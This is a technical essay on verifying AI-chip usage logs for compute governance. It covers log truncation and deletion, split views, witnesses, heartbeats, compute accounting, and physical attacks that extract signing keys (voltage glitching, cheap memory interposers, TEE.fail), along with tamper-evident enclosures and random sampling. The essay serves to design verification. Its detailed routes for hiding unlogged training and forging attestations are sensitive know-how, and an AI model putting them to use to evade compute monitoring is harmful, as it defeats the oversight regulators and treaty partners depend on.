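Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to reduce this risk. A signed running total that includes the regulator's latest nonce would serve as a report. If a chip has used only 5 of its 30 licensed days, the regulator can issue a licence for 5 more days instead of another 30, so the owner never has more than 30 days of use in reserve.

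## Deleted, truncated and never-written records

A deleted record leaves no date or signature to check, so the verifier has to infer from other evidence that it existed. The difficulty depends on the record's place in the log. Work that never produced a record is the hardest to detect.

Altered records are the easiest to catch. If the owner changes record 503, the chip's signature on it no longer matches, and the verifier can detect this with only the chip's public key. If the owner has stolen the private key and signed the new version, the verifier also needs a log head from after hour 503 that it received before the change.

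A record missing from the middle is nearly as easy to detect, because the next record's hash link, sequence number and running total reveal the gap. The verifier again needs only the public key, plus the later records.

### Cutting off the tail

If the newest records in a log are deleted, no later records exist to reveal the loss. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack, and consider it realistic because an intruder wants to remove the traces of the break-in, which are in the newest records.

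In Schneier and Kelsey's log, each entry has a hash link to the one before and a MAC made with that entry's own key. If the log has 1,000 entries and an intruder deletes the last ten, entry 990 still has a valid link and a valid MAC, so the shorter log passes every check. Using a new key for each entry doesn't prevent this, because the intruder hasn't forged anything.

The server could detect the cut if it knew how many entries to expect. According to Ma and Tsudik, this takes either a continuous connection or a machine that logs at a fixed rate. They reject a fixed rate as wasteful because most servers log events that arrive unevenly, but an hourly usage log already has one. A chip that started its log 1,000 hours ago should have 1,000 records. But a chip writes nothing while it is off, so an owner who deletes ten records can claim that the chip was off for ten hours.

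Ma and Tsudik's answer is the combined signature introduced earlier. In the version with shared keys, it is a single tag µ, which the machine updates with each new entry L:

µᵢ = H(µᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(Aᵢ, Lᵢ))

Aᵢ is the key for entry i. The machine then overwrites the old tag, erases the entry's MAC and replaces the key with its hash. An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only the tag µ₁₀₀₀ and the next key. To pass off the first 990 entries as the complete log, the intruder needs µ₉₉₀. The intruder can't invert the hash to recover µ₉₉₀, and computing it from the start requires the erased keys.

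In the public-key version, the machine may also have to keep the individual signatures, because some verifiers want to check one entry without reading the whole log. Anyone can then combine the first 990 signatures into a valid tag for a log that ends at entry 990. Ma and Tsudik therefore extend their schemes so that nobody can build a new combined signature from existing ones.

Unlike this intruder, the chip's owner could copy µ₉₉₀ from the disk while it is current and later present it with only the first 990 entries, so the tag has to stay in the chip's protected state. A chip with protected state can instead keep the ordinary log head there and sign it together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier can then detect truncation, because the remaining records don't lead to the signed head. The chip must still be working to produce this signature.

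### What the last anchor leaves open

Chips break, and an owner can break one on purpose. Without the chip, the verifier has to rely on the last anchor. If the owner deposits an anchor once a week, they can delete up to 168 hourly records and claim that the chip died just after the last deposit.

| Time between anchors | Records exposed | Work hidden per chip, at most | Chips needed to hide 10²⁵ operations |
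|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 | 3.6 units | 2.8 million |
| One day | 24 | 86.4 units | 116,000 |
| One week | 168 | 605 units | 16,500 |
| 30 days | 720 | 2,592 units | 3,900 |

Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so destroying 16,500 of them would cost about $500 million. Old chips are worth much less, though, and an owner about to retire that many could schedule the secret run for their last week of use. The owner might also report the chips as destroyed but keep using them, so the verifier should ask to see what is left of them.

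The verifier can remove the incentive by assuming that a dead chip ran at top speed from its last anchor until the next one was due. If 5% of an honest owner's 100,000 chips die each year, then with weekly anchors the verifier would add as much as 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations a year to the owner's total, nearly a third of the AI Act's threshold. With daily anchors the figure is 4.3 × 10²³, which an honest owner would probably accept.

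### When the whole log is gone

A fire can destroy the disks that hold all 43,800 records. If the chip survives, its protected total still covers all the work but doesn't show when the chip did it. If the chip burns too, the verifier has only what it collected earlier. A log head proves that a log existed, but it is a hash, so the verifier can't recover the total from it. The verifier should therefore collect each chip's latest signed record along with the head. At 200 bytes per chip, that is 20 megabytes for 100,000 chips.

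An owner might instead delete the whole log and claim that it never existed because the chip was never switched on. Ma and Tsudik call this a total deletion attack. In their scheme, the machine registers its first keys with the server and writes a fixed first entry, such as "START", before it goes into service. The server then knows that a log with at least one entry exists. An AI chip could similarly send the verifier a first record at installation, before it does any work.

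Their machine also ends its log with a closing entry and erases its remaining keys. If a log has no closing entry, something interrupted it. When a chip is retired, a closing record would show whether the records of its last week are complete. However, the chip would have to stop working permanently after signing this record, or the owner could close the log and keep using the chip without logging it.

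### Two logs for two verifiers

Suppose a company receives a national subsidy for each hour its chips are busy, while a treaty limits how much they may be used for training. The company would have a reason to show the subsidy office a log of busy chips and the treaty inspectors a log of idle ones. Showing different versions of a log to different parties is called a split view. The subsidy office and the inspectors could each check that their own version only grows and find nothing wrong.

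As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* explains, a dishonest log server can show different versions of the log to different clients if it can tell them apart, but it has to continue both versions forever, because each client accepts only extensions of what it saw before. If two clients with different versions compare their log heads, they will discover the discrepancy. The server has signed both heads, so its operator can disown one only by claiming that someone else had taken over the server.

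The site head is the weak point in a chip log because the owner runs the computer that builds it. That computer could build a tree with a chip's latest head for one verifier and a tree with a week-old head for the other.

Web certificate logs face the same threat. *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency* (Dowling, Günther and colleagues) describes "gossiping", in which browsers, auditors and monitors share the heads they have received. Browsers can do this through the websites they visit or by reporting to an auditor they trust, but the design has to limit what this reveals about people's browsing. Two treaty partners have an easier task because they only have to compare two site heads. But they have to remember to do it, and they learn about a split only after both have accepted a false log.

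Witnesses can stop a split view before anyone accepts it. A witness keeps the last head it signed for each log and works as follows:

1. The owner sends the new head, the number of records and a consistency proof from the last signed head.
2. If the proof succeeds, the witness signs the new head and stores it in place of the old one.
3. If the proof fails, the witness refuses and keeps the conflicting head as evidence.

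Verifiers accept only heads that enough witnesses have signed. A witness never receives the records. It stores a 32-byte head and an 8-byte count for each log, which comes to 4 megabytes for 100,000 chips with one log each.

A single witness could take a bribe and sign both versions. If a head needs signatures from four of five witnesses, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, an overlap like that among the helper machines that store counters. Two conflicting heads can then both pass only if at least three witnesses sign both. The log can also keep running with one witness offline. An honest witness that restored its memory from an old backup might sign a conflicting head by mistake, so witnesses need rollback protection too.

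A witness's signature also works as an anchor. But it doesn't show that the records are true, and the witness can't sign a head that the owner never sends.

### What silence means

A heartbeat is a signed message that the verifier expects at fixed times, even when there is nothing to report. In a log that records only jobs, an idle chip produces no entries, so it looks the same as a chip whose entries the owner has destroyed. With heartbeats, an idle chip sends an empty record every hour, so the verifier can tell when one is missing. If each heartbeat contains the latest sequence number, the verifier also knows how many records the owner must produce later.

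The verifier still can't tell from outside the building whether the chip has broken down, a technician has unplugged it, or the owner is blocking its messages.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose "liveness pings", cryptographic challenges that each important device must answer every few seconds. This leaves an owner little time to modify a device unnoticed, unless they have copied its key and can use the copy to answer the pings. But AI chips often fail or need maintenance, so Harack and colleagues conclude that a lost connection isn't reliable evidence of tampering and that the verifier needs other information, such as data on electric power. Baker and colleagues add that queries requiring a fast answer may be impossible at a site with no outside connection. The verifier could install a device at such a site to send the pings.

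If 1% of 100,000 chips send no records at any time for ordinary reasons, those 1,000 chips could do 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year at top speed, about three times the AI Act's threshold. An owner could therefore hide a large run within the normal rate of missing records.

Most silent chips eventually report again, however, and their protected totals then show how much work they did in the meantime. The verifier can concentrate on chips that stay silent, for example by requiring the owner to show an inspector any chip that has been out of contact for 30 days.

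### Work that no record covers

If the owner runs a chip without its meter, or runs one that the verifier doesn't know about, the existing logs have no gaps. The sequence numbers are complete, the totals add up and the witnesses have no reason to refuse to sign.

Cryptographic proofs about logs don't cover records that were never written. Dowling and colleagues prove that a dishonest log operator can't present two sets of entries under one head, falsely prove that the log contains an entry, or drop old entries between two heads that pass a consistency check. They say they leave out threats in which a party fails to act, which include an owner never having a record written.

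Certificate logs partly address missing records by signing a promise to include each certificate. A submitter who later can't find the entry can use that promise as evidence against the log. Work on an AI chip begins inside the owner's building, and no outsider holds a comparable receipt for it.

Other chips' logs are the nearest substitute for a missing record. If chip A's log shows that it sent 40 gigabytes to chip B in one hour, and B's log shows that it received nothing, one of the two logs is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could require proof that the others in their cluster are running the logging software. Alternatively, the main processor could list every chip in the cluster in its signed certificates. An owner could still avoid both checks by building a whole cluster from chips that don't log.

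Baker and colleagues propose a hardware counter that rises with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware, to catch an owner who temporarily replaces the logging firmware. At two billion cycles a second, five years is 3.2 × 10¹⁷ cycles, which fits in 8 bytes. An unexpected rise between inspections would mean the chip had run unlogged. Like any counter, this one needs protection against rollback, and it doesn't detect an owner who feeds false readings to genuine firmware.

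Evidence can also come from outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes that the verifier capture, hash and timestamp all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. If the chips' logs show an idle week but the network record shows heavy traffic, the owner would need to explain the difference. However, a training run that uses data already on site and leaves its results there would cause little traffic. Harack and colleagues also warn that inspecting all the data crossing the boundary wouldn't reveal its full meaning, because the owner could hide information in the last digits of numbers that look like noise. They suggest monitoring each group of chips as well as the whole site, so that an owner would have to defeat at least two devices.

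### Accounting for every chip-hour

Baker and colleagues propose a way to detect missing records without searching for each one. Each certificate that a chip signs for a piece of work would state how much computing the work took, for example in chip-hours. If the verifier knows from another source how much computing the owner's chips did in total, the owner can account for that total only by disclosing every certificate.

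A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the owner's certificates add up to 873 million, the missing 3 million are enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations at top speed. The AI Act's threshold is 0.32% of what this site can do in a year, so the verifier would have to know the total to within about a third of a percent to notice a single run of that size.

Baker and colleagues' version assumes that the verifier knows the number of chips and that the owner claims to have run them almost continuously. An owner who says the chips were idle for 5% of the year has 44 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for nearly 16 runs at the threshold. Signed empty records can account for the hours when the chips were on but idle, and power meters could roughly check the hours when they were off.

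The amount of work done in a chip-hour also varies. Baker and colleagues report that chips achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job, hardware and software. A job of 10²⁴ operations takes 463,000 chip-hours at 60% of peak speed and 926,000 at 30%. An owner who declares this job and claims 30%, but actually reached 60%, can use the other 463,000 chip-hours for secret work.

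For a version of the scheme that uses outside sensors, Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that every declared job ran as efficiently as possible. This prevents owners from falsely blaming inefficiency for extra chip-hours, but an honest owner with slow software then can't explain all of its chip-hours. They expect that significant uncertainty may remain even with better models of efficiency, and that uncertainty would have to be very small for a run of 0.32% to be detectable.

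An owner can also declare more work than its chips did. It could claim to have run the same job twice, submit code padded with calculations that the chips never performed, or declare chatbot answers that it could have predicted with less computation. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-duplicates, inspecting the code and repeating some of the intermediate calculations. They consider the padded code the hardest to detect. If each chip counts its own operations, the padding has to run and use up capacity, but the verifier then has to trust the counters it wanted to check.

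*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* combines several of these methods. Its verifier checks a random sample of records that the owner committed to in advance, and it lists resource accounting, air-gapping and physical monitoring as additional defences. Sampling can test only the records that exist, so the other defences are needed for missing ones. Accounting seems best suited to large omissions, such as a tenth of a site's capacity, and is probably too coarse to detect a single run at the AI Act's threshold on a site this big.

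### Making delivery a condition of work

A chip could also be designed to stop working unless its records arrive, as in the daily licence exchange described earlier. In Baker and colleagues' version, chips lose some functions if no confirmation comes back in time. For a usage log, the chip would send its new records and log head, and the verifier would return a signed receipt containing the same head. The chip would continue only if that head matched its own. Without the head in the receipt, the owner could deliver a shortened log and pass the receipt on to the chip.

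If the chip sends its records every day and stops after seven days without a receipt, the owner can still withhold up to 168 records, as with weekly anchors. But the chip then stops, and the owner can't do this again until the chip has delivered the missing records and received a new receipt.

This protection can also stop honest owners' chips when their connections fail. With daily delivery and a seven-day limit, the chips can keep working through an outage of at least six days. With hourly delivery and a one-day limit, they may stop after as little as 23 hours. If all 100,000 chips then stopped for a day, the owner would lose 2.4 million chip-hours. For chips that cost $30,000 and last five years, that is about $1.6 million of their value, not counting any delay to a training run.

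The chips could slow down before they stop. Harack and colleagues mention licences that set a chip's maximum performance, though only as a very hypothetical idea. A chip that fell to half speed after one day without a receipt and stopped after seven could do at most 346 units of unreported work, instead of 605 at full speed. But an honest site would lose half its capacity from the second day of an outage. Harack and colleagues also suggest that a late request for a licence could trigger an inspection, and the same rule would work for late records. With 100,000 chips and regular breakdowns, though, many records would be late, and inspectors would have to choose which to investigate.

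Harack and colleagues discuss three arrangements for signing licences, which is similar to signing receipts. If the verifier signs, it could shut down the owner's data centre by refusing. If the owner runs the signing system under the verifier's observation, the owner can leave the agreement and keep its chips running. Several parties could also share the power to sign, but if all of them must agree, any one could stop every chip by refusing or by losing its key.

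Baker and colleagues describe a version of owner control in which a small, known set of the owner's chips approves licences, and the verifier monitors every message to those chips but has no veto. This would suit a usage log, because the verifier mainly needs to receive the records. The owner should keep spare approval chips in a secure place, since anyone who sabotaged the working ones could stop the whole site.

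### Which evidence catches which case

The table assumes that the owner hasn't extracted the signing key and can't roll back the chip's protected state. Heartbeats contain the latest sequence number, and "outside copies" means anchors, witnessed heads or delivered records. Bold marks cases where deletion or missing work goes undetected.

| Case | Signatures and hash links | Head and total read from the chip | Outside copies | Heartbeats | Compute accounting |
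|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered record | Detected | Detected | Detected if older than the last copy | **Undetected** | **Undetected** if the hours stay the same |
| Record removed from the middle | Detected | Detected | Detected if older than the last copy | Detected | **Undetected** if smaller than the margin of error |
| Tail cut off | **Undetected** | Detected while the chip works | **Undetected** since the last copy | **Undetected** since the last heartbeat | **Undetected** if smaller than the margin of error |
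| Whole log lost | **Undetected** if the owner denies that a log existed | Total survives, details don't | Detected, but records since the last copy are gone | Detected, but only the number of records survives | Detected, but the details are gone |
| Work never recorded | **Undetected** | **Undetected** | **Undetected** | **Undetected** if the chip keeps reporting | **Undetected** if smaller than the margin of error |
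| Different logs for two verifiers | **Undetected** | Detected if both verifiers read the chip | Detected by witnesses, or if the verifiers compare copies | **Undetected** if both logs have the same length | **Undetected** if the hours are the same |

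## Physical attacks on the signing chip

An owner who extracts a chip's signing keys can write all later entries in its log without the chip. As with any stolen key, the owner can also rewrite records added since the verifier's last anchor, except those protected by forward security.

The owner can load the keys into an ordinary computer, which then answers the verifier's nonces, sends heartbeats and deposits log heads as if it were the chip. Meanwhile the real chip can train a model, and all of the verifier's remote checks will succeed.

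The theft doesn't lower the total in the real chip's protected state, though. An inspector who connects the chip to their own computer will read a higher total than the one in the forged log, unless the owner has also tampered with the meter or got rid of the chip.

### One key per chip, or one for all

A run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days takes about 1,290 chips at top speed. If each chip has its own key, the owner has to extract 1,290 keys to forge all the chips' logs. If the manufacturer put the same key in every chip of a product line, the owner has to extract only one, and could take it from a scrapped chip that no inspector will ever see.

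A key shared by every chip of a model also makes genuine records easier to deny. Any government with one of those chips could extract the key and forge a record against a rival, so an owner caught by a genuine record could plausibly call it a fake. Petrie recommends unique secrets so that scanning one circuit doesn't compromise many chips.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger on Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private programs. All the computers that validate its transactions hold the same master key, so the researchers obtained the key for the whole network by breaking into the protected memory of one of them.

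Unique keys help only if the verifier checks which chip a key belongs to. The same researchers extracted an attestation key from one Intel server and could then sign false attestations for any other computer, because many services accept any genuine Intel machine. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer's certificate still ties a stolen key to the identifier of the chip it came from. A verifier with a list of the owner's chips can therefore prevent a stolen key from being used to forge any other chip's log.

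### What researchers have extracted

Voltage glitching is a brief, precisely timed disturbance of a chip's power supply that makes the chip skip a step or get it wrong. Petrie and Aarne call it the most common physical attack on Secure Boot. On unprotected devices, it can make the signature check accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed. Shen and Qin (2026) report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that researchers have loaded malicious firmware this way onto the security processor in AMD's chips.

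On an AI chip, such firmware could under-report usage and sign the false reports with the chip's own key. The chip checks its firmware at every start, so the owner would presumably have to repeat the glitch each time. Petrie considers glitch attacks on a single mechanism unreliable, and suggests detector circuits and randomly timed checks to make them even harder.

The attacks on server memory are cheaper and more reliable. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues placed an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot, and observed the encrypted data passing through it. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They obtained attestation keys from Intel servers that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program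 inside a protected virtual machine.

Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, also uses an interposer. Sakurai traces both attacks to the way server processors encrypt memory: the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided this but protected only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version had to cover up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for better hardware.

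These attacks also undermine GPU attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote user of Nvidia's confidential mode checks a signed statement from the server's main processor and a report from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's statement with a stolen Intel key and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Their workloads then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

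The attack did not require a key from the GPU. A usage log that the GPU signs internally would survive it, provided the key never leaves the chip. The H100's main memory is inside the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. The same $1,000 device would, however, defeat a log that software on the server's main processor assembles and signs. Petrie and Aarne describe software of this kind as the most straightforward option for third parties.

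Some keys can be extracted without physical access. Using only software, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Much like a chip that uses DICE, these processors derive a separate key for each firmware version, but the root secret, which Shen and Qin reached through old firmware, yields the keys for every version. AMD acknowledged the underlying firmware flaw in 2021 and issued a further security brief in May 2026. Updating the firmware doesn't restore a verifier's trust, because an owner who has already extracted the secret can sign as the updated version.

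### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD consider attacks on the memory bus out of scope. They designed confidential computing for data centres where customers rely on the operator for physical security. Academic designs often exclude physical attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to the properties of AI models on Intel processors and the H100, excludes both interposers and physically swapped GPUs. The H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes.

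Intel has also proposed a partial remedy, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs a certificate for its identifier. Sakurai's scheme does much the same for processors from several manufacturers. A customer can then confirm that a machine belongs to, for example, a large cloud company that guards its buildings. This is a sensible stopgap for cloud customers, but in a treaty inspection the company guarding the building is the one suspected of cheating. The certificate would help only if the verifier or a neutral party guarded the machines and signed it.

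### How far the argument from scale goes

The main obstacle to physical attacks is the number of chips an owner would have to alter unnoticed. Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded non-government groups, and states. Firms would mostly look for firmware flaws, while well-funded groups could also physically attack selected chips. States have laboratories that can cut into a chip and rewire its circuits, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for them to do this to thousands of chips one at a time.

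The number of chips an attacker must alter depends heavily on the size of the forbidden run. If each chip takes two days, a laboratory with 100 workbenches could alter the 1,290 chips needed for a 90-day run at the AI Act's threshold in 26 days. A run of 10²⁷ operations over a year needs about 31,700 chips, which would take the same laboratory 21 months. Having to alter so many chips is therefore a strong obstacle to the largest runs, but a determined state could probably manage a run at the threshold.

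The argument is weaker for cheap, fast attacks. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes per machine. The attacker must control the operating system, which a chip owner already does. At that speed, one team could attack the 161 eight-chip servers used in the 90-day run in about eight hours, although preparation would take longer. An interposer attaches to a part that technicians routinely replace, so it may leave no marks.

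Ansari regards supply-chain compromise as the more serious threat from states. An attacker who inserts a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging needs to do so only once to compromise a whole production run. Petrie suggests dismantling and imaging a random sample of new chips to look for unauthorised changes. But researchers have demonstrated backdoors that change only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which are hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

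### Enclosures that show tampering or respond to it

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to detect tampering, and most data centres already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but they doubt that an owner could defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips unnoticed.

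A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion and then erases the keys or destroys the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it. Cutting or drilling through a fine wire mesh in the walls changes the mesh's electrical properties, which can reveal the intrusion. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation and unusual temperatures. The sensors need a battery so that the owner can't disable them by cutting the power.

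A usage log mainly needs tamper evidence, because the verifier wants to know about past work but doesn't have to prevent future work. Erasing the keys when the enclosure is opened would still be valuable, since the owner would have no keys to extract. Destroying the chip goes further than a log requires and would make every false alarm expensive.

Tamper response is a mature technology for small devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four cryptographic devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the top physical-security rating under the US standard FIPS 140. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. But an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure must let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that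 is hard to estimate.

Larger enclosures are easier to design, but technicians have to open them more often. Meta's published figures for one training run imply about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, an enclosure with one chip would have a failure about every six years, a server with eight chips would have 1.4 a year, and a rack of 72 would have almost 13. Not every failure needs a repair, and the maker could include spare chips, but an enclosure that technicians open every month provides little evidence of tampering.

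A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in a piece of hardware. The chip measures those differences whenever it needs the key, so it doesn't have to store the key while the power is off. Petrie and Aarne suggest building a PUF into the enclosure's wall. Cutting the wall would change the measurements, and the chip could no longer produce the key it needs to sign records.

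Unlike active sensors, a PUF needs no battery. But producing the key from it may take seconds, so a fast attacker may reach the circuits before the next measurement. During use, the key also passes through ordinary wires and registers, where laboratory probes could read it. Designers could place those wires so that nobody can reach them without destroying the PUF.

### Opening 300 chips

Inspectors can check for physical changes by opening chips at random. If the owner has altered 1% of them, each chip has a 99% chance of being clean, and all 300 in a sample are clean with probability

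0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This chance hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so opening 300 chips works about as well for a fleet of a million as for one of 100,000. The table applies the same calculation to a fleet of 100,000 chips, with the altered ones running at top speed.

| Altered chips | Work they could hide in a year | Chance that 300 openings find one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
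|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 318 | 10²⁵ | 62% | About 940 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 95% | About 300 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | Almost 100% | About 30 |

At $30,000 a chip, destroying a sample of 300 costs $9 million, or 0.3% of the fleet's price. A sample of 940 costs $28 million, which seems acceptable for a treaty but expensive for a yearly check by a domestic regulator.

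The arithmetic assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they miss half, opening 300 chips gives them only a 78% chance of detecting one when 1% are altered, and they need to open about 600 to get back to 95%. The sample must also include chips that the owner has reported as broken. The inspectors should announce the serial numbers only on arrival, so that the owner has no time to swap chips.

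Opening a chip can't reveal an attack that only copied its key. Before opening a sampled chip, inspectors should therefore read its protected total with their own equipment and compare it with the owner's log. The same sampling odds apply to forged logs as to altered chips.

### Recorders outside the owner's chips

Some researchers would rather not depend on the owner's chips at all. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends giving low priority to processors that two rival states would both trust. According to the paper, nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The paper's design therefore never relies on seals, PUFs or hardware signing keys as the only defence.

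The recorders would be network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The verifier would install them on the links into groups of AI servers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, specify such a device for the links between a data centre and the outside world:

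1. The device hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier.
2. A passive splitter, made of fused glass fibre, gives the owner an identical copy of the hashes. The owner recomputes them to confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.
3. The owner stores the original traffic.
4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to isolated computers on site, which repeat the work and release only a verdict.

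The recorder does not depend on a key inside the owner's chip. It works with chips that are already installed and, unlike a retrofitted Interlock, needs no enclosure around each accelerator. A site has far fewer external links than chips, so guarding the taps on those links is much easier than guarding every chip. The MIRI paper still calls for cameras, sensors or guards around the taps, on the grounds that hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a state is unlikely to be available soon.

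The paper aims for a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally below 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, those limits would be $300 million and $30 million. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than that. Storage adds to the cost. A site with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging per token, would send out 6.9 petabytes a day before compression. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible fraction of a data centre's cost.

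Taps at the building's edge miss work whose results stay inside, so the verifier may want smaller boundaries. For chatbot services, the MIRI design allows a boundary around every few hundred accelerators. Training uses many more accelerators at once, so the verifier would need a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its much faster internal network.

The owner might also smuggle results out by hiding them in the small random variations of chatbot answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. They hope to close this channel by making the calculations exactly repeatable. Their design still needs testing on real hardware, and their software simulation handled only 39 megabits a second, while a typical link carries 100 gigabits.

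### The nuclear inspection standard

Ansari's standard of tamper-evident assurance requires that cheating be more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and that cheating by states be detectable. It is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of nuclear material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. No single measure has to be perfect, because a state that wants to appear compliant has to get past all of them.

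The MIRI paper relies on the same logic, but the comparison with nuclear material is imperfect. Unlike diverted uranium, a copied key leaves no shortage in the accounts. The closest equivalent is a difference between the chip's protected total and the log, which inspectors can find only by reading the chip directly.

Inspectors also need an agreed way to handle anomalies that have innocent causes. If maintenance accidents broke the seals on 0.1% of an honest owner's 100,000 chips, inspectors would have 100 suspicious chips to explain. The MIRI paper warns that a cheat can pass off real tampering as a malfunction, and that treating every fault as a violation would soon cause an agreement to collapse. It proposes testing the system beforehand to learn its normal error rate, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that end in a finding of either technical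 error or malice.
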